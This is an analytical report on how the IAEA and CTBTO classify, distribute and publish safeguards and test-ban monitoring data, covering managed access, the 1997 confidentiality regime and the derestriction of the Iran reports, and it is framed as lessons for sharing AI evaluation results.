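# Confidentiality and release rules for IAEA safeguards and test-ban monitoring data, and what they suggest for AI evaluation results

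## What the two agencies collect and who may see it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) are international bodies in Vienna that monitor how states use nuclear technology. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The CTBTO operates a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion underground, underwater or in the atmosphere. Each body has a permanent staff, called the Secretariat, which is separate from the member states and holds information that other governments, journalists and scientists would like to have.

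The IAEA keeps most of what it learns about a country inside its Secretariat and gives member states its findings. The CTBTO sends the measurements themselves to every member state, though not to the public. Governments that test AI models face a similar choice when they consider sharing results with one another, and the two agencies have decades of experience with it.

### The IAEA and its safeguards

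The IAEA has about 180 member states, which meet once a year in a General Conference. The 35-country Board of Governors ("the Board") receives the safeguards findings and can declare a state in breach of its obligations, as it did with Iran in June 2025. Rafael Mariano Grossi has led the Secretariat as Director General since December 2019, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), a paper for a conference on a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons.

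The IAEA's right to inspect comes from its agreement with each state, which need not be an IAEA member. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all its nuclear material under IAEA checks. Five regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones require the same. Many states also accept an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols.

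IAEA safeguards coverage varies by state. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept safeguards only at selected facilities, and India and Pakistan accept them only on particular material and plants. North Korea is outside the monitoring altogether. According to a summary of the agency's 2025 figures by the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and made nearly 3,000 verification visits to more than 1,400 facilities and other locations.

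Much of the information comes from the state itself. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the 1968 safeguards system, which predates comprehensive agreements, but the basic paperwork has changed little since. The state submits design information about a facility early, so that the IAEA can judge whether safeguards will work there. It keeps accounting records of its material and operating records of its plants. It reports what material came in, what went out and what remains, with the chemical composition, physical form and location of the stock. It must also report without delay any loss of material beyond normal operating losses. An Additional Protocol extends the declarations to matters such as uranium mines, the manufacture of sensitive equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. A government or a company would want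 such files kept confidential because they could help a commercial rival or a thief.

Inspectors also take their own measurements. They count items, compare them with the records and measure radiation to establish what a container holds without opening it. They rely on seals and cameras between visits. Some instruments run unattended and transmit data from the site. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine use of this remote transmission at power reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Inspectors also take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories examine them for traces of uranium and plutonium. A particle too small to see can reveal that someone enriched uranium to a level the state never declared.

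The IAEA also receives information that doesn't pass through the inspected state. The Secretariat buys commercial satellite images and reads scientific and trade publications, and other governments share information, sometimes from their intelligence services. Both the state that this shared information describes and the state that supplied it have an interest in keeping it secret. The supplier may fear that disclosure would expose its methods or informants.

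The Secretariat uses all this information to make judgements that are themselves sensitive. For each state, a group of staff in the Department of Safeguards evaluates all the relevant information the IAEA holds. According to the IAEA, the group identifies the routes by which the state could acquire material for a weapon and estimates whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or more than five. The IAEA puts more inspection effort into short routes and those involving the most sensitive material. Publishing these estimates would in effect rank countries by how soon they could have material for a bomb. The Secretariat explained its revised procedure in informal consultations with 25 members of the Board, but the head of the Department of Safeguards, not the Board, approves the plan for each state.

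The published conclusion is very short compared with the volume of this material. For 75 states in 2025, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 63 others with both agreements in force, it could conclude this only about declared material, because its evaluation of possible undeclared activities was still going on. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, cites the same two figures in an EU statement to the Board.

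### The CTBTO and its sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. It is not in force because it first needs ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine of these ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty has broad support elsewhere, with 188 signatories and 179 ratifications after Tonga's accession in July 2026, according to Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*.

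The organization that the test-ban treaty foresees does not formally exist yet. A Preparatory Commission does its work, and the name CTBTO commonly covers both. Every signatory belongs to the Commission, whether or not it has ratified, so the United States, China and Russia are members with access to the data, while India, Pakistan and North Korea are not. The Commission's Provisional Technical Secretariat, led by Executive Secretary Robert Floyd, had 325 fixed-term staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about 139 million US dollars for that year.

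All signatories sit in the plenary that directs policy for the CTBTO's Secretariat, with no smaller board in between. Working Group B, a committee of their technical experts, examines the work in considerable detail. In 2025 it approved replacing the program that groups raw signals into likely events before human analysts review them, a change that the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes as a major advance in automated detection. IAEA staff decide comparable questions of method themselves and brief governments on them.

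The sensors form the International Monitoring System (IMS). Its full design has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. At the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of the stations as meeting its specifications, and eight more stood installed and awaiting certification. Four technologies make up the network:

- Seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground. The design has 170, of which 155 had certification.
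- Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans. There are only 11, all certified, because sound travels very far in water.
- Infrasound stations detect pressure waves in the air too low for human hearing. Of 60 planned stations, 54 had certification.
- Radionuclide stations draw in air and test it for radioactive particles. Of 80 planned, 73 had certification, and 40 of the sites are also to have equipment for radioactive noble gases, chiefly xenon, which can seep out of an underground test.

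A single station's reading is seldom enough to establish whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Analysts can use waves in the ground, water and air to locate an event and estimate its strength, but a large chemical explosion can produce waves much like those of a small nuclear one. Radioactive traces can show whether an explosion was nuclear, but they arrive later, if at all, and the atmosphere always contains some radioactive xenon from civilian sources.

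The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna receives and processes the signals, then makes the raw data and its analyses available to the signatories over a network that carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. The system operates provisionally, in preparation for the treaty's entry into force. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that no state can invoke an on-site inspection of a suspected test until the treaty is in force.

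### Data by consent and data from outside

Safeguards data describe the inside of a state's facilities, and inspectors can collect them only if the state lets them in. Treaties may oblige it to do so, but each visit still depends on its cooperation. In Iran that cooperation has partly failed. Speaking for the IAEA (2026) in March, Grossi told the Board that Iran still gave access to facilities untouched by the military attacks of June 2025, but had otherwise provided neither the reports nor the access that its agreement required. By June, inspectors had not seen the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan for a year, according to a joint statement to the Board by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The four governments also said that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about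 material there, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. All four are adversaries of Iran in this dispute, but their account of the missing reports and access agrees with Grossi's.

Seismic stations can detect an explosion without the permission of the country where it happens. North Korea has not signed the CTBT, but stations in other countries would still record the seismic waves from an explosion there. Monitoring stations record an event's time, place and strength, and perhaps some debris carried by the wind, but not the layout of a plant or the contents of a store.

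The contrast is not absolute, because the IAEA also uses satellite images and tips from other governments, and test-ban stations stand on some country's territory. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed an agreement or arrangement with the CTBTO on their facilities, and 42 of these are in force. Hosts must also pay for the upkeep of the auxiliary seismic stations, which are secondary to the primary stations but outnumber them. Some hosts struggle to do so, and two such stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operation only in 2025. A host could withhold its own station's data, but it could not easily prevent the network from detecting a test, because there are many other stations and national experts can add readings from their own instruments. Russia revoked its ratification of the treaty in 2023 but has not so far withdrawn from the monitoring. In 2025 the Secretariat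 held a training course in Dubna for the operators of Russian stations.

This difference in origin changes the consequences of a careless disclosure. An inspected state that sees its secrets in the newspapers can retaliate by restricting inspectors' access, which leaves the IAEA with less information. A state cannot stop foreign seismometers from recording its explosion. The two bodies also differ in who judges compliance. The IAEA draws conclusions about states, whereas the IDC supplies data and analyses to the signatories "for their assessment", in the words of the CTBTO, and leaves them to decide whether someone has broken the ban. Member states that must judge for themselves have a stronger claim to the underlying data than those that receive a finished conclusion.

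### The decisions in a release rule

Any rule for releasing verification results has to settle the same few matters, whatever is being verified. It must specify which information is confidential and who decides in doubtful cases. It must also cover distribution, the authorized transfer of information to member states only. A rule can allow distribution of raw data, analyses or only conclusions, either to all members or to a governing body. Some IAEA reports also go beyond the membership. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), on Iran, is addressed to the Board and in parallel to the United Nations Security Council.

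Publication, the authorized release of information to everyone, is a separate decision and may need somebody's consent. The IAEA issues some texts publicly from the start, such as the annual Safeguards Statement, which presents its findings and conclusions for the year. Others begin as restricted documents and become public only through a formal step called derestriction. Governments can request derestriction at a Board meeting, as the United States did in its *U.S. Statement* (2025), which ends with a request that the Director General's report "be made public". The rule also needs to address leaks, in which restricted information reaches the press or others not entitled to it.

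| Decision | IAEA safeguards | CTBTO monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Nearly everything the Secretariat learns through safeguards | Sensor data and IDC analyses, as far as non-members are concerned |
| Who decides | Safeguards agreements set the terms; the Board and the Director General apply them | The treaty sets the terms; the Preparatory Commission of all signatories applies them |
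| What members receive | Conclusions, and reports on particular states | Sensor data and IDC analyses |
| What the public receives | A yearly statement; other reports after derestriction | General reports and statements |
| Whose consent publication needs | The Board's; for some details, also that of the state concerned | The Commission's; no separate consent from the state where an event took place |
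| What follows a breach | The Secretariat can discipline its staff, but not a member state | The same; member states must themselves protect what they receive in confidence |

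## Deciding which safeguards information is confidential

The IAEA's duty of secrecy comes from several layers of rules. Its founding treaty, the Statute, binds its staff. A state's safeguards agreement binds the agency as a whole, and an Additional Protocol commits it to a more detailed system for protecting confidential information. Internal regulations cover document handling and staff conduct.

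### The ban on disclosure

Under Article VII.F of the Statute, the Director General and staff may not disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" learned through their official duties. Iran quoted this rule and most of the others in a letter of complaint to the Director General, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The rule does not define what makes information confidential. It also binds only individuals, so it does not restrain a government that has received a secret from the IAEA.

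Paragraph 5 of the model comprehensive safeguards agreement is wider. Under 5(a), the IAEA must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. Under 5(b)(i), it may not publish, or pass to any state, organization or person, any information it obtained in connection with carrying out the agreement. There is a narrow exception for the Board, which may receive "specific information" about how safeguards are working in a state, and for staff who need the information for their safeguards duties. Even then the IAEA may pass on only what its responsibilities require. (A separate clause, 5(b)(ii), sets the conditions for publishing summaries.)

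Someone must recognize a secret before the IAEA can take precautions over it, but the ban in 5(b)(i) needs no such judgement because it covers everything the IAEA obtains through safeguards, however trivial. The delivery date of a load of reactor fuel may be worthless to a competitor, but the IAEA still can't tell another government about it. Safeguards information is therefore closed to outsiders before anyone classifies it. Classification affects how carefully staff must handle a document and, according to Iran's account of the internal rules, who can later lift the restriction.

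As written, the ban depends on why the IAEA obtained the information, not on who supplied it, so it could cover even a satellite image that anyone can buy. The exception for the Board is vague because the agreement doesn't define how much information is "necessary". The Secretariat has to judge that each time it writes a report, and Iran has long argued that the reports give too much detail.

The 1968 safeguards system already contained the ban in almost the same words, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The system also allowed staff to share a secret only with the Director General and colleagues he had authorized to have it.

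### Asking for the minimum

The safeguards agreement limits what the IAEA may ask for, because the agency cannot leak a document it never received. Iran's agreement, in a passage taken from the model agreement, allows the IAEA to require only "the minimum amount of information and data" consistent with its responsibilities. For a facility, that means the minimum needed to safeguard the nuclear material there. The 1968 system had a similar limit, but only for the review of a plant's design.

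The minimum information the IAEA needs depends on what it has to find out. Tracking declared material through a known plant takes fairly little information. Looking for a plant that a state has hidden takes much more, and governments began to want the IAEA to do this after 1991, when the Director General reported that Iraq had violated its safeguards obligations. The main result was the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must describe every building on a nuclear site, including its use and contents, and supply a map. It must also report certain exports of equipment and its plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. Limiting the IAEA to the minimum could not settle the worries these requirements raised, because the minimum had grown.

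### How the 1997 regime came about

Governments made better protection of information part of the agreement on the protocol. When the Board considered the Secretariat's draft in June 1996, its chairman noted members' concern that strict confidentiality should cover both the information received and "the entire verification process". The Board then set up Committee 24 to negotiate the text. Representatives of 61 states attended its sessions, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997).

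The amount of new information worried the negotiators. Japan pointed out that the draft promised a "stringent regime" but provided no mechanism for one, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality. The negotiators were not responding to a known leak, and Spain told the committee that the agency had never had a problem with confidentiality. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) wrote a history for the US Department of Energy from the meeting records, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. They also knew of no case in which the IAEA had broken its duty under paragraph 5, although Iran had by then been complaining of leaks for years.

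The Secretariat agreed that the article needed more detail. It didn't want the procedures themselves in the protocol, however, because it expected to keep improving them and a treaty text is hard to change. Article 15 reflects this compromise. It requires a stringent regime against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information, and the regime must include provisions on:

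- general principles and measures for handling confidential information;
- conditions of staff employment that relate to protecting it;
- procedures for breaches and alleged breaches of confidentiality.

The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. Article 15 also covers information that the IAEA receives under the older safeguards agreements. The United Kingdom had proposed deleting the mention of information obtained through the protocol, but Germany, Iran, the United States and others wanted to be sure that all the information had the same protection.

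The final text left out several tougher proposals. South Korea suggested an independent commission of a few states to monitor the regime and check that inspectors followed the rules. Germany wanted every member state to treat a breach by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Spain asked for a clause on the agency's responsibility if it failed to keep information confidential. Rosenthal and colleagues observe that Article 15 requires procedures for a breach but leaves the Secretariat and the Board to decide who should do what.

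The IAEA developed the confidentiality regime alongside the Model Additional Protocol. The Secretariat reviewed its existing rules to protect both the information used in its evaluations of states and the information those evaluations produce, then submitted the regime to the Board in February 1997 as GOV/2897. In March the Board "generally endorsed" the regime but asked for a supplement, with wide support for consulting a group of experts first. On 15 May it approved the protocol without waiting for the supplement, which followed in November as GOV/2959.

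According to Iran's letter to the IAEA, the preamble of GOV/2897 recorded that the committee had assumed the Board would adopt the regime before the protocol or together with it. The regime was in that sense a political condition of the protocol, and the Board had met that condition only in part when it approved the protocol's text. Governments still had some leverage, because each state had to conclude its own protocol and could hold back if the supplement disappointed it.

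Iran's letter is also the source for the most important rule in the two documents. Citing paragraph 8 of GOV/2897 and paragraph 12 of GOV/2959, Iran says that a state may ask the IAEA to classify a particular document as "safeguards confidential", and that the agency may never declassify that document without the state's consent. Iran has long been in dispute with the IAEA over confidentiality and has an obvious interest in a strong right of consent. The letter's chronology matches the IAEA's own report where the two overlap, on the endorsement in March and the request for a supplement. But Iran also claims that Committee 24 had already agreed to the regime, while the committee's report to the Board mentions only a discussion, after which the Secretariat submitted its paper.

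Even on Iran's wording, a state may only *request* classification, which suggests that the Secretariat could refuse. Once the Secretariat has agreed, however, the state has absolute control over declassification. Iran also quotes a passage in which the internal regime starts from the IAEA's general task of spreading knowledge about the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and treats limits on safeguards information as a justified exception. Paragraph 5 instead starts from a ban. An official who read only the internal regime might conclude that some safeguards information could circulate freely, but the agreement with the state would still forbid it.

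### Staff who leave

The IAEA's 2002 staff regulations, as Iran quotes them, forbid employees to pass unpublished information to any person or government except in the course of their duties or with the Director General's authorization. Employees may never use this information for private advantage, and they need the Director General's written approval to publish anything based on it. All these duties continue after employment ends. Iran also says that departing staff must affirm that they have no confidential safeguards documents and promise not to reveal what they learned.

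Enforcement is harder once someone has left the agency, because dismissal and demotion mean little to a retired inspector. In 1996 Brazil raised the difficulty of prosecuting former inspectors, although Rosenthal and colleagues think it was using the problem to argue for giving the agency less information. The Secretariat said at the time that it was considering penalty clauses like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Germany's proposal would have gone further by bringing in national courts. Unless member states are obliged to involve their courts, the chance of a prosecution depends on whether the law where the former inspector lives protects an international organization's secrets.

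An injured state can also hold the IAEA responsible. The Secretariat told the committee that if the agency breached its international obligations, the model agreement required the parties to settle the matter under international law. That might bring the state some redress, but it does little to deter an individual.

Limiting what each person knows is more practical. The exception in paragraph 5 already confines information to staff who need it, and the IAEA does the same with environmental samples. When it introduced routine sampling in the 1990s, it adopted internal guidelines to keep the samples anonymous throughout the analysis. A laboratory worker can then measure the uranium in a particle without knowing which country it came from. A leaked measurement would do much less damage if the leaker could not name the plant. By June 1997 the IAEA had collected its first reference samples at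 eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material, in 26 states.

### Keeping information on the site

States can also stop some information from leaving their territory. Under paragraph 8 of the model agreement, a state may ask the IAEA to examine design information on the state's own premises if the state considers it especially sensitive. The state doesn't have to hand over the documents, but it must keep them readily available in case inspectors want to see them again.

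In the United States, a company can start this process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, normally forwards companies' safeguards submissions to the IAEA. Its regulation *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lets a company ask the NRC not to transmit particularly sensitive information that the company customarily holds in confidence. The company must identify the document, or the relevant part, and give full reasons when it submits the information.

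The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the US commitment to cooperate with the IAEA, and considers the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets. If it grants the request, it chooses where inspectors can examine the material. A company that wants to keep a document from the American public must request this separately under another rule, and approval of that request does not entitle it to withhold the document from the IAEA. This distinction is sensible because a document unsuitable for publication may still be safe with inspectors who are bound to secrecy.

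The regulation also lets the NRC withhold some information from the IAEA altogether, where the safeguards agreements permit. This partly reflects the United States' status as a nuclear-weapon state. When the Board approved the Additional Protocol, the American representative said the United States would accept all its provisions but reserve the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance.

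When inspectors can examine a drawing only on the premises, analysts in Vienna cannot compare it with a satellite image or return to it when a new question comes up, unless someone travels to the site again. If the state later shuts inspectors out, the agency loses access to the drawing as well as to the plant.

The model agreement also lets a state ask the IAEA to draw a special accounting boundary around a sensitive step in a production process. Inspectors can then check the nuclear material that goes in and comes out without studying how the machinery inside works.

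The Additional Protocol gave inspectors access to many more places, and so states wanted a more general form of protection. Under Article 7, a state may request managed access, which means agreed limits on what inspectors see or do during a visit. An operator might, for example, cover a machine while inspectors take samples around it. There are three permitted grounds:

- to prevent the spread of information that could help someone make nuclear weapons;
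- to meet requirements of safety or physical protection, meaning security against theft and attack;
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

Managed access lets a state restrict what inspectors see in a building, but the state must still report what the protocol requires about that building. The restrictions also must not prevent the IAEA from doing what it needs to do to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

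The list of grounds was the main point of dispute in the negotiation. The Secretariat's early text mentioned only safety and commercial secrets. Belgium asked to add physical protection, and Germany wanted to cover technology such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which it and three other countries had agreed to keep classified since the late 1950s. Germany also proposed "classified" information as a separate ground. The Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it wanted as classified. Australia at first supported "national security" as a ground, but later had doubts because the phrase could be interpreted in different ways. The committee left out both terms.

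Greece wanted to add that the IAEA would decide which activities were necessary. The chairman thought the addition unnecessary because the committee generally understood this already. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that the state decides which items are, for example, commercially sensitive, while the IAEA decides what its inspectors must do regardless. Their reading is well supported, but the evidence for the IAEA's authority to decide is in the minutes of a meeting. The Greek amendment would have put that authority in the treaty, where it would have been harder for a state to contest in a dispute.

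A weakness of the arrangement is that it can leave very little time to negotiate what inspectors may see. A state may tell the IAEA in advance where it is likely to want managed access, but it does not have to, and Article 7 sets no deadline for a request. The Secretariat reported that advance warning had worked easily in field trials and helped to avoid surprises. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a visit under the protocol. For a building on a site where inspectors are already working, it may give only two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances.

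### Who should classify?

The inspected party usually knows best which information would be harmful to disclose. An engineer can tell which dimension in a drawing gives a company its lead over competitors, but an inspector may not. The company or state also bears the loss if the information gets out. A government that can protect its secrets has less reason to resist inspection.

But that government may also have something to hide, and it can use a confidentiality label to hide it. The Dutch objection to "classified" information applies to any label that a state can attach without giving a reason. A state can also ask for too much confidentiality. Iran has asked the Secretariat to treat all information from its verification work in Iran as confidential, citing the danger of armed attack. The strikes of June 2025 showed that the danger was real, but a label that covers everything doesn't help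 staff tell a facility's vulnerable points from its routine paperwork.

The Secretariat is better placed to apply one standard to every country, and it has no stake in concealing a state's violation. But its officials might classify a document to hide an inspector's mistake or to avoid a quarrel with an influential member. They might also be careless with trade secrets, since a leak would not harm them. Article 15 requires the Board to review the regime periodically, but it provides no independent check on how the Secretariat classifies a particular document.

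Splitting the decision deals with some of these problems. In managed access, the state identifies the secret but must justify protecting it on one of the listed grounds, and it cannot use the secret to block necessary verification. The US rule puts a regulator between the company and the IAEA and requires reasons for each document. Both arrangements make blanket claims of confidentiality harder to sustain.

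The rule on declassification, as Iran describes it, has no comparable check. Iran mentions no expiry date and no requirement for the state to show that a document is still sensitive, so the state could keep a plant's drawings closed long after the plant was demolished. However, the state cannot veto everything the IAEA may do with the contents. Paragraph 5 allows the agency to give the Board specific information without the state's consent where the agency's responsibilities require it. Greater use of this exception by the Secretariat makes it harder for a state to use classification to hide a violation from the Board, but it also makes the state less certain that its secrets will stay in the Secretariat.

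Consent is hardest to apply to the IAEA's own assessments, which draw on material from several sources. If consent applies to individual documents, as in Iran's account, it is still unclear whether the inspected state, a government that supplied intelligence, or the Secretariat should control the assessment.

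## Reporting inspection findings to member states and publishing them

In 2025 the IAEA took nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. For most states, it publishes the result of this work as a single sentence, and it uses the same sentence for dozens of them.

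### How measurements become a yearly conclusion

Before inspectors travel, the staff group that evaluates a state decides what it needs to find out. Under a procedure that the Secretariat had applied to 45 states by June 2025, the group has a target for detecting each step on the possible routes to weapons material, and it chooses inspections and other checks to meet those targets. The IAEA told its General Conference that one visit can serve several targets.

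If the group finds no sign that the state has diverted material, the IAEA draws a positive conclusion. A table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, pairs each finding for 2024 with the conclusion drawn from it. The conclusion is always stronger than the finding, because the IAEA can miss something. The inference is reasonable only if the IAEA would probably have noticed a diversion, which depends on how much access it had.

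| Agreements in force | What the IAEA found | What it concluded | States, 2024 | States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | No sign of diversion or of undeclared material and activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | No sign of diversion; evaluation of undeclared activities still going on | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 61 | 63 |
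| Comprehensive agreement only | No sign of diversion | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 | 32 |
| Agreement on particular items | No sign of diversion or misuse | The safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities | 3 | 3 |
| Voluntary agreement of a nuclear-weapon state | No sign of diversion | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 | 5 |
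| Comprehensive agreement with an original small quantities protocol | Too little access to judge | No conclusion | 15 | 11 |
| Iran | No sign of diversion at sites that the 2025 attacks left untouched | Partial conclusion for 2025 | Among the 31 | 1 |

The IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 175 of 190 states for 2024. Sada El-Balad, citing the agency's latest statement, reported 179 of 190 for 2025. The increase came from states moving to revise their agreements with the agency, not from inspection findings. All 15 states without a conclusion for 2024 had the original 1974 version of the small quantities protocol, which is for states with little or no nuclear material. That version suspends both the state's duty to give the IAEA an initial report on its material and the agency's right to inspect. Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia took steps to adopt a revised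 text during 2025, leaving 11 states without a conclusion.

The IAEA had also changed its own policy. The Board called the original protocol a weakness in 2005, but judging by JAEA's comparison figures, the Secretariat kept drawing conclusions for states with that protocol until the 2024 statement. Someone who followed only the totals would have seen coverage fall and then partly recover, and might have wrongly concluded that states' behavior had worsened and then partly improved.

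The 2025 total is also misleading about Iran. The other groups in the table add up to 178 states, so the 179th state with a conclusion must be Iran. But Iran's conclusion doesn't cover the material at the sites attacked in June 2025, which includes a large quantity of highly enriched uranium.

For 2024, Iran received the IAEA's usual yearly statement about declared nuclear material. In June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The two are compatible because the Board was mainly concerned with undeclared material, which the statement did not cover. But someone who read only the statement would have had no warning of the dispute.

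### The Safeguards Implementation Report

These conclusions come from the Safeguards Implementation Report, which the Secretariat submits to the Board each year. Member states receive the full report in confidence. The IAEA publishes the report's Safeguards Statement with a background section and a summary. The Board discussed the report for 2025 on 9 June 2026, according to a statement by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026).

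Governments can still talk about their own results. Shimizu (2026), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, noted that Japan had received the most favourable conclusion every year since 2004. He also mentioned that the report highlighted a laboratory which Japan and the IAEA run together at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. The United Arab Emirates publicized its own favourable conclusion, the fourth in a row, as reported by Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*

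This kind of disclosure does not harm confidentiality, since the state is revealing facts about itself. But it skews the public record, because states have an incentive to announce good results and can leave the details of poor ones in the restricted report.

### Reports on a single country

When a yearly sentence about a country is not enough, the Board can ask the Director General for a report on that country. In November 2024 it requested a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran, due by spring 2025. The IAEA's resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2025/25, 31 May 2025), described undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations and Iran's limited cooperation in explaining them. The Board found Iran in non-compliance 12 days later.

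The Board asked for more in November 2025, after the attacks had interrupted inspections. In resolution GOV/2025/71, it requested a report before each quarterly meeting with the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, as well as an inventory of centrifuges.

This request bears on Iran's complaint that the reports go beyond what is necessary, which is the limit the safeguards agreement sets. In its 2021 letter to the IAEA, Iran objected to detailed figures in the Director General's reports and to the details officials give in informal technical briefings. A Board resolution listing the details the Board needs is good evidence that they are necessary for its work. But it isn't conclusive, because if it were, the Board could remove the limit by asking for everything.

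Although the reports are called "Board documents", they also reach governments outside the Board. The Secretariat distributes them through a restricted website called GovAtom, which, according to Iran, has more than 1,000 users from all the member states. Iran wants only the 35 Board members to have access. The safeguards agreement somewhat supports this, since its exception mentions only the Board. But Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Once the Board has made such a finding, it is hard to argue that other members should not be allowed to know the grounds for it.

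### How GOV/2026/8 became public

In one example of these rules in practice, the IAEA Secretariat prepared *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), document GOV/2026/8, in response to the Board's request of November 2025.

- On 20 November 2025 the Board adopted the resolution requesting regular reports.
- On 27 February 2026 the Director General issued the report, with the marking "For official use only". He addressed it to the Board and, in parallel, to the Security Council.
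- At the Board's March meeting, Grossi presented the report and described its main finding in his opening statement.
- On 4 March the Board derestricted the report.

The report was therefore officially restricted for five days, although journalists quoted it on the day it was dated, as in The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. According to a stamp on the public copy, the Board derestricted the report at its meeting on 4 March. The stamp doesn't record whether there was a vote or whether Iran objected.

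The preceding report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), GOV/2025/65, was released in the same way. It is dated 12 November 2025, and the Board derestricted it eight days later. An earlier report in the series, GOV/2025/53 (IAEA, 2025), is on the agency's website. In these cases, restriction delayed publication until the Board had met, but was not meant to keep the contents from the public for long.

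The public text of GOV/2026/8 is detailed. Its paragraphs are numbered from 1 to 57 without gaps, and an annex lists Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities and one smaller location. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, when the attacks began. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms and the rest was an estimate.

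In the report, the IAEA also identified the facilities it believed the attacks had affected and quoted several of Iran's letters. It described regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The agency admitted that it did not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant was. The report contains no facility drawings, sample results or names of inspectors.

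Publication in March revealed nothing new about the size of the stockpile. Inspectors had been unable to update the figures, so they were identical, to the tenth of a kilogram, to those made public in November. The new details were mostly about access, the exchange of letters and the activity visible in satellite images. Anyone assessing the harm from publication would have to consider those details separately from the figures that were already public.

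### Does publication need Iran's consent?

Under paragraph 5(b)(ii) of the safeguards agreement, the Board may publish "summarized information on nuclear material" if "the States directly concerned agree". In a 2021 letter, Iran objected on this basis that the reports are too detailed to count as summaries and that it has not consented to their publication.

Iran cites Code 5 of its Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical rules that accompany its safeguards agreement, to show what a summary should look like. Code 5 allows the IAEA to publish a list of the facilities that contain safeguarded material, and the amounts and types of nuclear material "in terms of effective kilograms", a unit that combines mass and enrichment. Iran contrasts this with reports that give quantities down to the gram and describe how its plants are built and operated.

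GOV/2026/8 clearly gives more detail than Code 5 describes, so Iran's argument on this point is strong. It gives separate masses for four levels of enrichment. Its list of facilities is also longer than the one Code 5 describes, because it includes two reactors under construction that contained no nuclear material.

The Board's practice implies that it can publish such reports without the state's consent. One possible justification is that paragraph 5(b)(ii) covers only statistics about nuclear material, whereas a country report is about whether a state has kept its obligations. But this does not help the Board much, because a compliance report outside that paragraph's permission to publish summaries still falls under the general ban in paragraph 5(b)(i).

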